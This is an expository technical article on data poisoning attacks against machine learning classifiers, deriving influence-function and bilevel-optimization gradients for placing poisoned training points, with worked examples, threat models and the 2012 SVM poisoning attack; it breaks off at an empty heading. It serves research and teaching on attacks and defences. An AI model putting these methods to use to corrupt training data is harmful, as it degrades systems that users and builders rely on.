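# Crafting Data Poisoning Attacks with Influence Functions and Bilevel Optimization

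## Data poisoning as an optimization problem with training inside it

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a machine learning model's training data to make the trained model misbehave. It is possible because many training sets come from sources that the model's builder does not control, such as public web pages, crowdsourced labels or user feedback. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, give the example of PDFRate, an online service that checked PDF files for malware and let users confirm or dispute the result. A dishonest user could gradually degrade the service by submitting false corrections. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than a hundred papers, list Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case. Tay learned from its conversations with users and began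 making offensive statements.

Users corrupted Tay without mathematics, but a more technical line of research computes the features of the training examples that would do the most damage. For classifiers, Cinà and colleagues trace this work back to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). One of the main tools in this research is the influence function, a formula from robust statistics that estimates how a model's parameters change when one training point gets slightly more weight.

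### Training loss and test loss

A training example consists of features $x$ (word counts in an email, or the pixels of an image) and a label $y$ (spam or not spam). A model with parameters $\theta$ turns features into a prediction, and a loss function $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ puts a number on how bad that prediction is. In a linear classifier with labels $+1$ and $-1$, the prediction is the sign of $\theta^\top x$. A common loss for it is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\theta^\top x})$, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Training means finding the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training set $D$:

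$$\hat\theta(D)=\arg\min_\theta\; L(\theta;D),\qquad L(\theta;D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 .$$

The last term, the regularizer, penalizes large parameters, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A model in use has to make predictions on examples outside its training set. Test loss is the average loss on such examples, without the penalty, and test error is the share of them that the model gets wrong. An attacker usually cares about the error but works on the loss, because a small change in $\theta$ typically flips no predictions, so the error gives no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues mapped both quantities on a two-dimensional example and found that the loss followed the error closely. But the loss can also rise while the error barely changes. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*,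 Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) attacked a spam classifier with poisoned data amounting to between 5% and 20% of the clean data. Over that range, the loss that their attack maximized rose from about 908 to 998, while the drop in test accuracy stayed at 26 to 27 percentage points.

### Poisoning and its neighbours

An *adversarial example* is normally an input that an attacker alters after training so that the model misclassifies it. Security researchers call this kind of attack evasion, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In data poisoning, the attacker instead alters the training data, which changes the parameters, and leaves the test inputs alone.

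Backdoor attacks require access to both training data and test inputs. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels or a pair of sunglasses on a face, to some training images and usually gives them a chosen label. After training, the model handles ordinary images normally but assigns the chosen label to images that contain the trigger. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on poisoning image classifiers, describes this as a tradeoff in which the attacker must be able to tamper with test inputs but need not decide beforehand which ones to have misclassified. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats "targeted backdoor poisoning" as a single category, whereas targeted attacks as discussed below involve no trigger.

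Poisoning attacks without a trigger are either indiscriminate or targeted. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the average test error and make the model useless to everyone, while a targeted attack aims to change the prediction only on chosen test inputs. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a road sign classifier. An indiscriminate attack tilts the whole boundary between stop signs and speed limits, while a targeted attack bends it just enough to put one stop sign on the wrong side. Targeted attacks are harder to notice because accuracy on other inputs barely changes.

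Attackers also differ in whether they can add training examples or alter existing ones. Both added and altered examples count as poisoned points. Biggio and colleagues argue that addition is the practical case, because an outsider can rarely edit a company's database but can often contribute to it, for instance by leaving malware where researchers collect samples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies alterations by whether they change labels, features or both. When the features change so slightly that a person would still assign the same label, the attack is called clean-label.

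Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, cover adding and altering training data in one framework. The attacker may change up to $B$ items, or may alter every item with a penalty that grows with the size of the alteration. The second option can give the attacker a great deal of access to the training data. Cinà and colleagues object to attacks on neural networks that perturb nearly the whole training set, because few real attackers have that access and it is unsurprising that an attack with it succeeds.

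### The usual threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker can do and know. Most of this research assumes a well-informed attacker with a fixed budget. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) describe this threat model as a game in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The attacker adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned points to $n$ clean training points, where $\epsilon$ is the poisoning fraction, and the victim (the model together with its training procedure) trains on all of them. With 1,000 clean emails and $\epsilon = 3\%$, the attacker adds 30 emails and the victim trains on 1,030. Koh and colleagues keep $\epsilon$ at 3% or below, reasoning that real attackers may control only a small part of the data, while Costa and colleagues go up to 20%.

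The attacker is assumed to know the learning algorithm and its loss function. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish between perfect and limited knowledge of the training data. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the clean training set. Biggio and colleagues make this assumption but call it generally unrealistic, and they point out that an attacker could instead collect a substitute sample from the same distribution. With this limited knowledge, the attacker trains a model on the substitute sample, designs the poisoned points against that model, and relies on them doing similar harm to the real one. An attacker who doesn't know the learning algorithm can also design the points against a substitute model.

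Some attacks also assume that the attacker knows the test inputs, though papers do not always make this explicit. Koh and colleagues give their attacker the test set. In other designs, the attacker optimizes on one held-out sample and measures the damage on another. Cinà and colleagues warn that optimizing and scoring a targeted attack on the same inputs inflates its success rate and does not guarantee that the attack survives a small change in the input, such as a new photograph of the same object in different light.

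Koh and colleagues assume a knowledgeable attacker on the principle of security by design, which holds that a system should withstand even someone who knows how it works. A defender cannot check how much an attacker has found out, and the attacker may know things the defender does not. For example, an attacker who wants a "fake news" classifier to pass every page from one website knows the test inputs because they choose them. The assumption also covers weaker attackers, because if the best possible attack with 3% poisoned data does little harm, no attacker with the same budget and less knowledge can do more.

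But that inference requires the best possible attack, and current methods mostly find attacks that are good but not optimal. The damage from a known attack is a lower bound on the worst case, so low damage may reflect a weak search as much as a robust model. The worst case also doesn't predict what happens in practice. Cinà and colleagues accept such threat models as stress tests but add that nobody knows how well these attacks would work against production systems.

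### The bilevel problem

With these pieces in place, an indiscriminate attack has a compact statement. Write $D_c$ for the clean training set, $D_p$ for the poisoned points, and $\mathcal F$ for the set of points the attacker may use (images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, for example). The attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p\subset\mathcal F,\;|D_p|=\epsilon|D_c|}\; L_{\text{test}}\big(\hat\theta\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\; L(\theta;\,D_c\cup D_p).$$

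The attacker chooses the poisoned points so that the parameters with the lowest loss on clean plus poisoned data have the highest possible loss on held-out data. This is a bilevel problem because the attacker's objective (the outer problem) depends on the solution to the victim's training (the inner problem). The poisoned points affect the held-out loss only through the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, which the attacker cannot set directly.

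Other attacks have the same form but a different outer objective. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimizes the loss on the chosen inputs with the attacker's desired labels, plus the ordinary loss on clean held-out data to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. Mei and Zhu's attacker minimizes the distance between the trained parameters and some desired ones, plus a penalty for changing the data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), another survey, treats the bilevel problem as the general form of data poisoning and describes the other methods as heuristics for solving it. Data poisoning has also become a standard test for optimization algorithms. For example, *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) includes a poisoning task on images of handwritten digits.

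The formula refers to "the" minimizer of the training loss, but some models have many parameter settings with equally low training loss, and these may differ in test loss. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore require the outer objective to use the solution that training reaches. This problem does not arise for logistic regression with a penalty $\lambda>0$, because the training loss is strongly convex (it curves upward at least as fast as a fixed parabola in every direction) and so has exactly one minimizer.

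### Why the problem is hard

Finding poisoned points by trial and error requires a complete training run for each candidate set, because its effect on the test loss is unknown until training has produced new parameters. This is feasible in two dimensions. To map the effect of a single poisoned point, Biggio and colleagues took 50 training points in the plane, placed one extra point at locations across a square, trained a new support vector machine each time, and measured its error on 1,000 held-out points. Their handwritten digits, however, have 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be $2^{784}$, or roughly $10^{236}$, images to try for a single poisoned point. Estimating the gradient of the test loss by changing one pixel at a time takes far fewer training runs, but it still takes 785 for every step of the search, and about thirty times as many for thirty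 poisoned points.

A search that follows the slope faces another difficulty, which is that the outer problem is not convex. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads to the lowest value. Training a logistic regression or a support vector machine is convex in this sense, and it is tempting to expect the attacker's problem to inherit the property. It does not, as a very small case shows. Take the model $y=\theta x$, with squared error as the loss and no penalty. Suppose that all clean examples lie on the line $y=x$ and that their squared features add up to 10, so that training on clean data gives $\theta=1$. The attacker adds one point with label $-1$ and may place its feature $x$ anywhere between $-3$ and $3$. For any fixed $x$ the training loss is a parabola in $\theta$, with its minimum at

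$$\hat\theta(x)=\frac{10-x}{10+x^2}.$$

If the held-out data also follow $y=x$ and have a mean squared feature of 1, the test loss is $(\hat\theta(x)-1)^2$. It is about 0.40 at $x=3$ and about 0.10 at $x=-3$. It falls to zero at $x=0$ and $x=-1$, with a local maximum of 0.0006 between those two points. An attacker who starts at $x=1$ and moves uphill on the loss reaches $x=3$, the best attack. Starting at $x=-2$ leads to $x=-3$, which does a quarter of the damage, and starting at $x=-0.5$ leads to the small local maximum, which does almost none.

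Training is convex in $\theta$ when the data are fixed, but this does not make the attacker's problem convex, because the minimum moves as the data change. In logistic regression, a poisoned point's gradient is its feature vector times a factor that depends on $\theta^\top x$, so the attacker's unknowns and the victim's unknowns multiply each other. Costa and colleagues reformulated the attack so that products of this kind were its only non-convex part. They then used SCIP, a solver that searches for the global optimum and maintains a proven bound on how much better any remaining solution could be. They ran it for one hour on each of 128 combinations of eight datasets, four poisoning fractions and four versions of the set-up, and it never proved that it had found the best attack. In the smallest case, with 64 clean points and three poisoned ones, the attacker had 27 numbers to choose. After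 an hour, SCIP could not rule out an attack with 9% more loss than the best it had found.

Just finding a damaging attack took far less time. A local search from five random starting points averaged under a second on seven of the eight datasets. Mei and Zhu note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. In practice, attackers settle for local searches like this one or approximations.

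Researchers have developed three ways to make such methods practical by avoiding blind retraining. Biggio and colleagues, and later Mei and Zhu, differentiate the condition for a minimum. The trained parameters must keep satisfying this condition as a poisoned point moves, which determines how the parameters change. Muñoz-González and colleagues differentiate through the training steps, working backwards from the final parameters one update at a time. Koh and colleagues first choose the parameters they want the victim to end up with, called decoy parameters, and then search for data that make training produce them.

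## The gradient of test loss with respect to a training point

An attacker who improves a poisoned point in small steps needs to know which changes to its features raise the test loss. The gradient of the test loss with respect to those features gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. The attacker can compute this gradient after one training run by differentiating the condition that the trained parameters minimize the training loss. Estimating it by changing one pixel at a time would take 785 training runs for a handwritten digit.

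### Differentiating the condition for a minimum

Suppose that the victim trains on a set $D$ of $N$ points, clean and poisoned together, and that one of the poisoned points has features $\tilde x$ and label $\tilde y$. The attacker picks the label at the start and keeps it, because a label such as "spam" cannot change by a small amount, and then varies $\tilde x$. At the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ the training loss is at its lowest, so its gradient with respect to the parameters is zero:

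$$\frac1N\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\nabla_\theta\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)+\lambda\hat\theta=0 .$$

This equation holds for any $\tilde x$ the attacker chooses, as long as $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters that training produces with that $\tilde x$. The left side therefore stays at zero as $\tilde x$ varies, so its derivative with respect to $\tilde x$ is also zero.

Moving the point affects the left side in two ways. The point's own loss gradient is one of the $N$ terms, and it changes directly with $\tilde x$. The rate of this change is the mixed second derivative $M=\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\hat\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)$, a matrix with one row for each of the $p$ parameters and one column for each of the $d$ features. The trained parameters also respond to the move, and this changes all $N$ terms and the penalty. The rate of that change is the Hessian of the training loss, $H=\nabla^2_\theta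 L(\hat\theta;D)$, times the unknown response $d\hat\theta/d\tilde x$. The two effects must cancel:

$$\frac1N M+H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\tilde x}=0\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\tilde x}=-\frac1N H^{-1}M .$$

The test loss depends on the poisoned point only through the parameters. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to $\tilde x$ is the response of the parameters multiplied by $g=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)$, the gradient of the test loss with respect to the parameters:

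$$\nabla_{\tilde x}\,L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)^\top=-\frac1N\,g^\top H^{-1}M .$$

The factor $M$ measures how the point's pull on the parameters changes as its features change. $H^{-1}$ converts this into movement of the parameters, which is large in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. The vector $g$ converts that movement into a change in test loss. A poisoned point therefore helps the attacker most if it can push the parameters in a direction that the rest of the training data barely constrain and that strongly affects the test loss.

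### A worked example

The one-parameter model $y=\theta x$ also lets us check the formula by hand, this time with half the squared error, $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$, as the loss and again without a penalty. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) differentiates the same loss to attack ridge regression, with a penalty and random noise added to the training objective. That paper shows that the noise does not complicate the derivation, because it affects the gradient only through the trained parameters.

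Let the clean data be $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, which lie exactly on a line of slope 1, and let the poisoned point be $(x,-1)$. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products of features and labels divided by the sum of the squared features:

$$\hat\theta(x)=\frac{5-x}{5+x^2}.$$

The test point is $(1,1)$, so the test loss is $\tfrac12(\hat\theta-1)^2$ and $g=\hat\theta-1$. If the poisoned point starts at $x=1$, the trained slope is $4/6\approx0.667$ and $g\approx-0.333$.

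For this loss, the second derivative with respect to $\theta$ at a point is its squared feature. The three points contribute 1, 4 and 1, so the mean is $H=2$. The mixed second derivative at the poisoned point is $M=2\hat\theta x-\tilde y=1.333+1=2.333$. With $N=3$, the formula gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx}=-\frac13\cdot\frac12\cdot2.333\approx-0.389,\qquad \frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{dx}=(-0.333)(-0.389)\approx0.130 .$$

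Differentiating the closed-form slope directly gives $(x^2-10x-5)/(5+x^2)^2$, which at $x=1$ is $-14/36\approx-0.389$ and matches the value above exactly. Nothing so far is an approximation. The attacker learns from one trained model that moving the point to the right raises the test loss.

Approximation enters when the attacker takes a step of finite size. If the point moves from $x=1$ to $x=2$, the linear prediction for the new slope is $0.667-0.389=0.278$, but retraining gives $0.333$. The prediction for the test loss errs in the other direction. It is 0.185, and the true value is 0.222, because the test loss curves upward in $\theta$. Further out, the gradient at $x=1$ is no guide at all:

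| Poisoned feature $x$ | Trained slope $\hat\theta$ | Test loss | Gradient of test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.056 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.173 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.033 |
| 10.48 | −0.048 | 0.549 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.037 | 0.538 | −0.001 |

The harm peaks at $x=5+\sqrt{30}\approx10.48$ and then declines. A point with a very large feature dominates the fit, so the victim's line passes close to $(x,-1)$ and its slope is close to $-1/x$, which approaches zero as $x$ grows. Linear extrapolation from $x=1$ gives a slope of about $-3.0$ at the peak, but the true slope there is $-0.048$.

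The gradient can also vanish where the training point still affects the model. At $x=0$ the trained slope is exactly 1 and the model predicts the test point perfectly, so $g=0$ and the gradient of the test loss is zero. An attacker who starts there and follows the gradient never moves, even though moving the point would change the slope ($d\hat\theta/dx=-0.2$).

### Upweighting influence and perturbation influence

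Statisticians had most of this formula decades before anyone used it for poisoning. *Detectability without Interference* (2026), a paper on auditing the privacy of trained models, traces influence functions to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics. Statisticians used them to find data points with an outsized effect on a fitted model. Their datasets were small, and one analysis from 1980 had 24 points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to modern classifiers, chiefly to find the training examples responsible for a given prediction. Their later paper with Steinhardt uses it only for poisoning.

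The classical influence function concerns a point's weight, and its features stay the same. Add a copy of the loss at a training point $z=(x,y)$ to the training objective with a small weight $\alpha$, and let $\hat\theta_\alpha$ be the new minimizer. The same differentiation as before, this time with respect to $\alpha$, gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\alpha}{d\alpha}\Big|_{\alpha=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(\hat\theta;z),\qquad \mathcal I_{\text{up}}(z)=-g^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(\hat\theta;z).$$

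The second quantity is the upweighting influence of $z$ on the test loss, a single number for each training point. A positive value means that giving the point more weight raises the test loss. Each point has weight $1/N$ in the training average, so removing it corresponds to $\alpha=-1/N$ and changes the test loss by about $-\mathcal I_{\text{up}}(z)/N$.

In the worked example at $x=1$, the loss gradient of the poisoned point is 1.667 and its upweighting influence is 0.278. The predicted fall in test loss from removing the point is 0.093. Removing it actually lowers the loss from 0.056 to zero, so the prediction implies an impossible negative loss. The first-order estimate is inaccurate here because the training set has only three points, so removing one is a large change. The estimate is much better with large datasets. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits,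 took the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image, and retrained without each of them in turn. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones.

Upweighting influence identifies points that matter, but an attacker who designs a point needs to know how to change its features. For this purpose, Koh and Liang replace $z$ with an altered point $z_\delta=(x+\delta,y)$ by moving weight from one to the other. The effect on the parameters is the difference between two upweighting effects, and for small $\delta$ the difference between the two loss gradients is approximately $M\delta$. Moving the whole point means moving a weight of $1/N$, so the parameters change by about $-\tfrac1N H^{-1}M\delta$, as in the derivation above. The resulting gradient of the test loss is the perturbation influence:

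$$\mathcal I_{\text{pert}}(z)^\top=-\frac1N\,g^\top H^{-1}M .$$

It is a vector with one entry per feature, and moving the point in its direction raises the test loss fastest.

Sources treat the factor $1/N$ inconsistently. Koh and Liang leave it out when they define perturbation influence and include it when they explain how to compute it. They also print a minus sign in one intermediate approximation where the substitution gives a plus. Koh and colleagues leave the factor out of their attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues' notation also allows the training loss to be a sum over points. The Hessian is then $N$ times larger, so its inverse already includes the factor. In the worked example, the summed Hessian is 6, and $-2.333/6$ is again $-0.389$.

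Omitting the factor doesn't change the gradient's direction, so it doesn't harm attacks that use only the sign of each entry, like Koh and Liang's, or that try several step sizes and keep the best, like Koh and colleagues'. But the factor is needed to predict how much damage a change will cause. Without it, the test-loss gradient in the example would be 0.389 instead of 0.130. The factor also explains why a single poisoned point has little effect when the training set is large. If the training set contained each clean point 100 times, the response of the slope at $x=1$ would fall from $-0.389$ to $-0.006$.

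Unlike the gradient, moving weight between two points does not require $\delta$ to be small. An attacker could use the difference of two upweighting influences to estimate the effect of adding a word to an email or changing a label. Koh and Liang point out this possibility but did not test it. The estimate is still first-order in the weight, however, and in the worked example it is less accurate than the gradient. For the move from $x=1$ to $x=2$, it predicts a slope of 0.167 and the gradient predicts 0.278, while the true slope is 0.333. The estimate uses the Hessian from before the move, but the move raises the summed Hessian from 6 to 9, which makes the parameters harder to shift.

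### The same gradient from bilevel optimization

*Beyond backpropagation* (Zucchet and Sacramento, 2022) reviews how to differentiate the outer objective of a bilevel problem when the inner problem has no closed-form solution. The gradient is the sum of the outer variable's direct effect on the outer objective and its indirect effect through the inner solution. The indirect term contains the inverse Hessian and the mixed second derivative of the inner loss. In poisoning, the outer variable is the poisoned point $\tilde x$ and the outer objective is the loss on clean held-out data. That data does not include $\tilde x$, so the direct term is zero and the indirect term is the perturbation influence.

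If the attacker could choose the point's weight instead of its features, differentiating the outer objective with respect to that weight would give the upweighting influence $\mathcal I_{\text{up}}$. Koh and Liang state that, for continuous data, their attack is mathematically equivalent to earlier attacks by Biggio and colleagues and by Mei and Zhu, who worked from the optimality conditions of training without mentioning influence. Optimization papers often call this gradient of the outer objective a "hypergradient". *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026), for example, derives it by assuming that the inner problem has a unique minimizer.

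All of these derivations rely on the implicit function theorem. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition assumes that the trained parameters are a differentiable function of the data, even without an explicit formula for that function. The theorem guarantees that such a function exists near a given solution if the inner loss is smooth enough and its Hessian there is invertible.

The attacker uses this gradient in a loop. In each round, the attacker trains a model on the clean and poisoned data, computes the gradient at each poisoned point, moves the points a small distance along it, and returns any point that has left the feasible set to the nearest permitted position. Muñoz-González and colleagues optimize one poisoned point at a time and pass over the set repeatedly, whereas Koh and colleagues update all the points after each round of training. Retraining lets the attack go further than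 the linear prediction permits, because each new gradient is exact at the new position. In the worked example, this loop with small steps moves the point from $x=1$ to $x=10.48$, where it stops.

### Computing the gradient without inverting the Hessian

The Hessian is a single number in the worked example, but in general it is a $p\times p$ matrix. Koh and Liang's classifier for ten digits has $784\times10=7{,}840$ parameters, so its Hessian has 61 million entries. The Hessian of an image network with 25 million parameters has about $6\times10^{14}$ entries, which would take about 2.5 petabytes to store at four bytes each. The computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of $p$.

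Two observations avoid this cost. The first concerns the order of multiplication. The response $d\hat\theta/d\tilde x$ has one column per feature, and computing it means solving a linear system for each column. Thirty poisoned images with 784 pixels each would require 23,520 solves. The attacker has no use for the response itself, only for its product with $g$. Since $H$ is symmetric, the attacker can compute the vector

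$$s=H^{-1}g$$

once, and then obtain the gradient for each poisoned point as $-\tfrac1N s^\top M$. In the worked example, $s=-0.333/2=-0.167$, and $-\tfrac13(-0.167)(2.333)$ is again 0.130. The vector $s$ does not depend on which training point the attacker is considering, so one solve serves all of them, clean or poisoned. It does depend on the test objective. An attacker who wants to raise the average loss on 1,000 test inputs needs one solve, because the average has a single gradient $g$, while an attacker who designs separate poisons for 100 targets needs 100.

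The other observation is that solving for $s$ requires only products of the Hessian with vectors, never the matrix itself. The product $Hv$ measures how the training gradient changes as the parameters move a short way in the direction $v$, so the difference of two ordinary gradients approximates it:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta+hv;D)-\nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta;D)}{h}\qquad\text{for small }h .$$

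Automatic differentiation gives the exact product with about as much compute as a gradient. The same finite-difference method gives $s^\top M$, using the gradients with respect to the poisoned point's features at $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\theta+hs$. These computations don't store anything larger than a vector of $p$ numbers.

The conjugate gradient method uses these products to find $s$ as the vector $t$ that minimizes $\tfrac12t^\top Ht-g^\top t$. When the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the training loss curves upward in every direction, this function has a unique minimum at $H^{-1}g$. In exact arithmetic the method finishes after at most $p$ iterations, and in practice far fewer give a good approximation. Each iteration needs a full pass through the training data, which is slow for large datasets.

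A cheaper alternative samples the data. It starts from $v_0=g$ and repeats

$$v_j=g+(I-H_j)\,v_{j-1},$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss at one randomly chosen training point, or at a small batch. If every $H_j$ were the full Hessian, the $v_j$ would be partial sums of the series $g+(I-H)g+(I-H)^2g+\dots$, which converges to $H^{-1}g$ when the eigenvalues of $H$ lie between 0 and 2. In the worked example $H=2$, and the recursion alternates between $-0.333$ and 0 forever. Dividing the loss by 4 cures this. The recursion then goes $-0.333$, $-0.5$, $-0.583$ and on towards $-0.667$, and dividing the limit by 4 gives the correct $-0.167$.

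Koh and Liang ran this recursion for 5,000 steps, sampling one point per step, and averaged the results of ten runs. On their digit classifier, the influence estimates were accurate even though the ten runs drew only 50,000 samples in total, fewer than the 55,000 points in the training set. The procedure was also significantly faster than conjugate gradients. A single run gave noisier estimates but still identified the most influential points.

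The recursion, called LiSSA, has a reputation for being hard to tune. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists it as one of two popular methods for this computation, along with EKFAC, which replaces the Hessian with a structured approximation that is easy to invert. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) shows that the recursion is stochastic gradient descent on the same bowl-shaped function that conjugate gradients minimize. So the average over many runs approaches the right answer, but a single run may never settle if the batches are too small, because a small batch can have much sharper curvature than the whole dataset.

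Klochkov and Liu derive settings for the scaling, batch size and number of steps from the matrix's trace and largest eigenvalue, which can be estimated beforehand. They recommend at least 100 examples per batch and 150 steps for an image network with 11 million parameters, and at least 200 words or word pieces per batch and 2,000 steps for a language model with 7 billion parameters. Both recommendations assume that the Hessian is replaced by a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and that a small multiple of the identity matrix, called a damping term, is added to make the system easier to solve.

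Even with these savings, each step of an attack requires training a new model, solving for $s$ and projecting onto the feasible set. Koh and colleagues did not test this attack on a dataset of 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 features because the attack was too slow.

### What the derivation assumes

The argument depends on five premises. Regularized logistic regression trained to convergence satisfies the first three, but deep networks trained from scratch violate several of them.

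1. Training reaches a minimum. The derivation starts from a gradient of exactly zero, and a real training run stops a little short. Zucchet and Sacramento give a reassuring bound for strongly convex losses with well-behaved second derivatives, in which the error in the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance from the minimum plus the error in solving for $s$. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that a loose stopping rule can still make the gradient too imprecise to use.

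2. The minimum is unique. The formula describes how one particular minimum moves. If the training loss has several, the victim may arrive at a different one from the attacker's, and the gradient then describes the wrong model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), which computes poisoning gradients for several classifiers, notes that the optimality conditions may have more than one solution.

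3. The Hessian exists and is invertible. The hinge loss of a support vector machine has a corner and is straight on either side of it, so attackers substitute a smoothed version. A smooth loss can fail too. Zucchet and Sacramento's example is, in the notation used here, the training loss $\theta^4-a\theta^2$, where $a$ depends on the data. For negative $a$ the minimum is at $\theta=0$. At $a=0$ the second derivative there is zero, and for positive $a$ the minimum has split into two, so no single derivative describes the change. Limits on the parameters cause a similar problem, as *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025), a paper on attacks against transport systems, explains. The trained parameters may then vary continuously with the data without being differentiable. If the victim in the worked example could not learn a negative slope,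 $\hat\theta$ would fall to zero at $x=5$ and stay there, with a corner at that point.

4. The change is small. The gradient is exact only at the poisoned point's current position and for the current parameters, so the attacker has to take short steps and retrain between them. Moving many poisoned points at once can break this premise even if each one moves only slightly, because their effects on the parameters add up.

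5. The attacker's model matches the victim. The attacker computes $g$, $H$ and $M$ on a copy of the victim, with the same loss, the same penalty and the same data. Suppose that the victim in the worked example also has a clean point $(3,3)$ that the attacker does not know about. The attacker still places the poisoned point at $x=10.48$, which produces a test loss of 0.472, while the best position against the real victim is $x\approx28.5$, with a loss of 0.518. The mismatch costs the attacker little here, but the formula gives no warning of how much it will cost in other cases.

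## Poisoning support vector machines

The support vector machine (SVM) breaks one of these assumptions because its loss has a corner, where the Hessian does not exist. The attack that Biggio and colleagues published in 2012 needs no Hessian because it differentiates the conditions that a trained SVM satisfies at each training point. Until then, researchers had studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors. The 2012 paper won the Test of Time award of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022) reports that the committee counted it among the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning.

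### Three kinds of training point

An SVM predicts the sign of $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, where $w$ is a weight vector and $b$ a bias. Its hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$, is zero when a point lies on the correct side of the boundary with $y f(x)\ge 1$. Below that value it grows in a straight line. Training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big).$$

The constant $C$ sets the price of violations and equals $1/(\lambda N)$ in the earlier notation. The solution has the form $w=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i x_i$, in which every training point has a dual weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$, and the weights satisfy $\sum_i\alpha_i y_i=0$. The dual weight measures how hard a point pulls on the boundary, and it divides the training set into three groups:

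| Group | Dual weight | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Margin support vectors ($S$) | between 0 and $C$ | $y f(x)=1$ exactly |
| Error support vectors ($E$) | $C$ | $y f(x)<1$, too close to the boundary or on the wrong side |
| Reserve points ($R$) | 0 | $y f(x)>1$, safely on the correct side |

Deleting a reserve point from the training set would not change $w$ or $b$. An error support vector has its weight at the cap. Only the margin support vectors have weights that can increase or decrease slightly, and the attack's derivation depends on this.

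### Differentiating the optimality conditions

The attacker adds one point $x_c$ with a fixed label $y_c$ to raise the total hinge loss on a separate validation set. Let $K_{ij}=x_i^\top x_j$ and $Q_{ij}=y_iy_jK_{ij}$. Then $g_i=y_if(x_i)-1$ equals $\sum_j Q_{ij}\alpha_j+y_ib-1$. In a trained SVM, $g_i=0$ for margin support vectors, $g_i<0$ for error support vectors and $g_i>0$ for reserve points.

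Suppose that the poisoned point is an error support vector and moves so slightly that no point changes group. The error support vectors keep the weight $C$ and the reserve points keep the weight 0. The margin weights $\alpha_S$ and the bias must then adjust so that every margin support vector stays at exactly $g_i=0$ and the weighted labels still sum to zero. Differentiating these equations with respect to $x_c$ gives a linear system:

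$$\begin{bmatrix}0&y_S^\top\\ y_S&Q_{SS}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial b/\partial x_c\\ \partial\alpha_S/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix}=-\alpha_c\begin{bmatrix}0\\ \partial Q_{Sc}/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix}.$$

The right side holds the direct effect of the move on the margin support vectors' predictions, and the left side holds the changes in weights and bias that cancel it. The system has one unknown per margin support vector plus one for the bias, regardless of the number of features. With 100 training images of 784 pixels each, the system is much smaller than the Hessian.

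The solution gives the gradient of the validation loss:

$$\nabla_{x_c}L_{\text{val}}=-\sum_{k:\,g_k<0}\left(Q_{kS}\frac{\partial\alpha_S}{\partial x_c}+\alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c}+y_k\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}\right).$$

The sum runs over the validation points with non-zero hinge loss, which avoids the corner of the hinge. The middle term is the poisoned point's own contribution to the prediction at validation point $k$, and the other two come from how the rest of the model responds. The last formula in the 2012 paper lacks the leading minus sign that the paper's definition of the loss requires.

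Every term in the gradient contains the factor $\alpha_c$, either explicitly or through the solution of the system. If the poisoned point becomes a reserve point, $\alpha_c$ is zero, so the gradient vanishes and the attack stops.

If a poisoned point lies on the margin, the system of equations must also include that point's own condition, in which its features multiply the weights of all the other points. Biggio and colleagues' system omits these extra terms, so their gradient is exact only for a poisoned point that violates the margin.

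### The ascent loop

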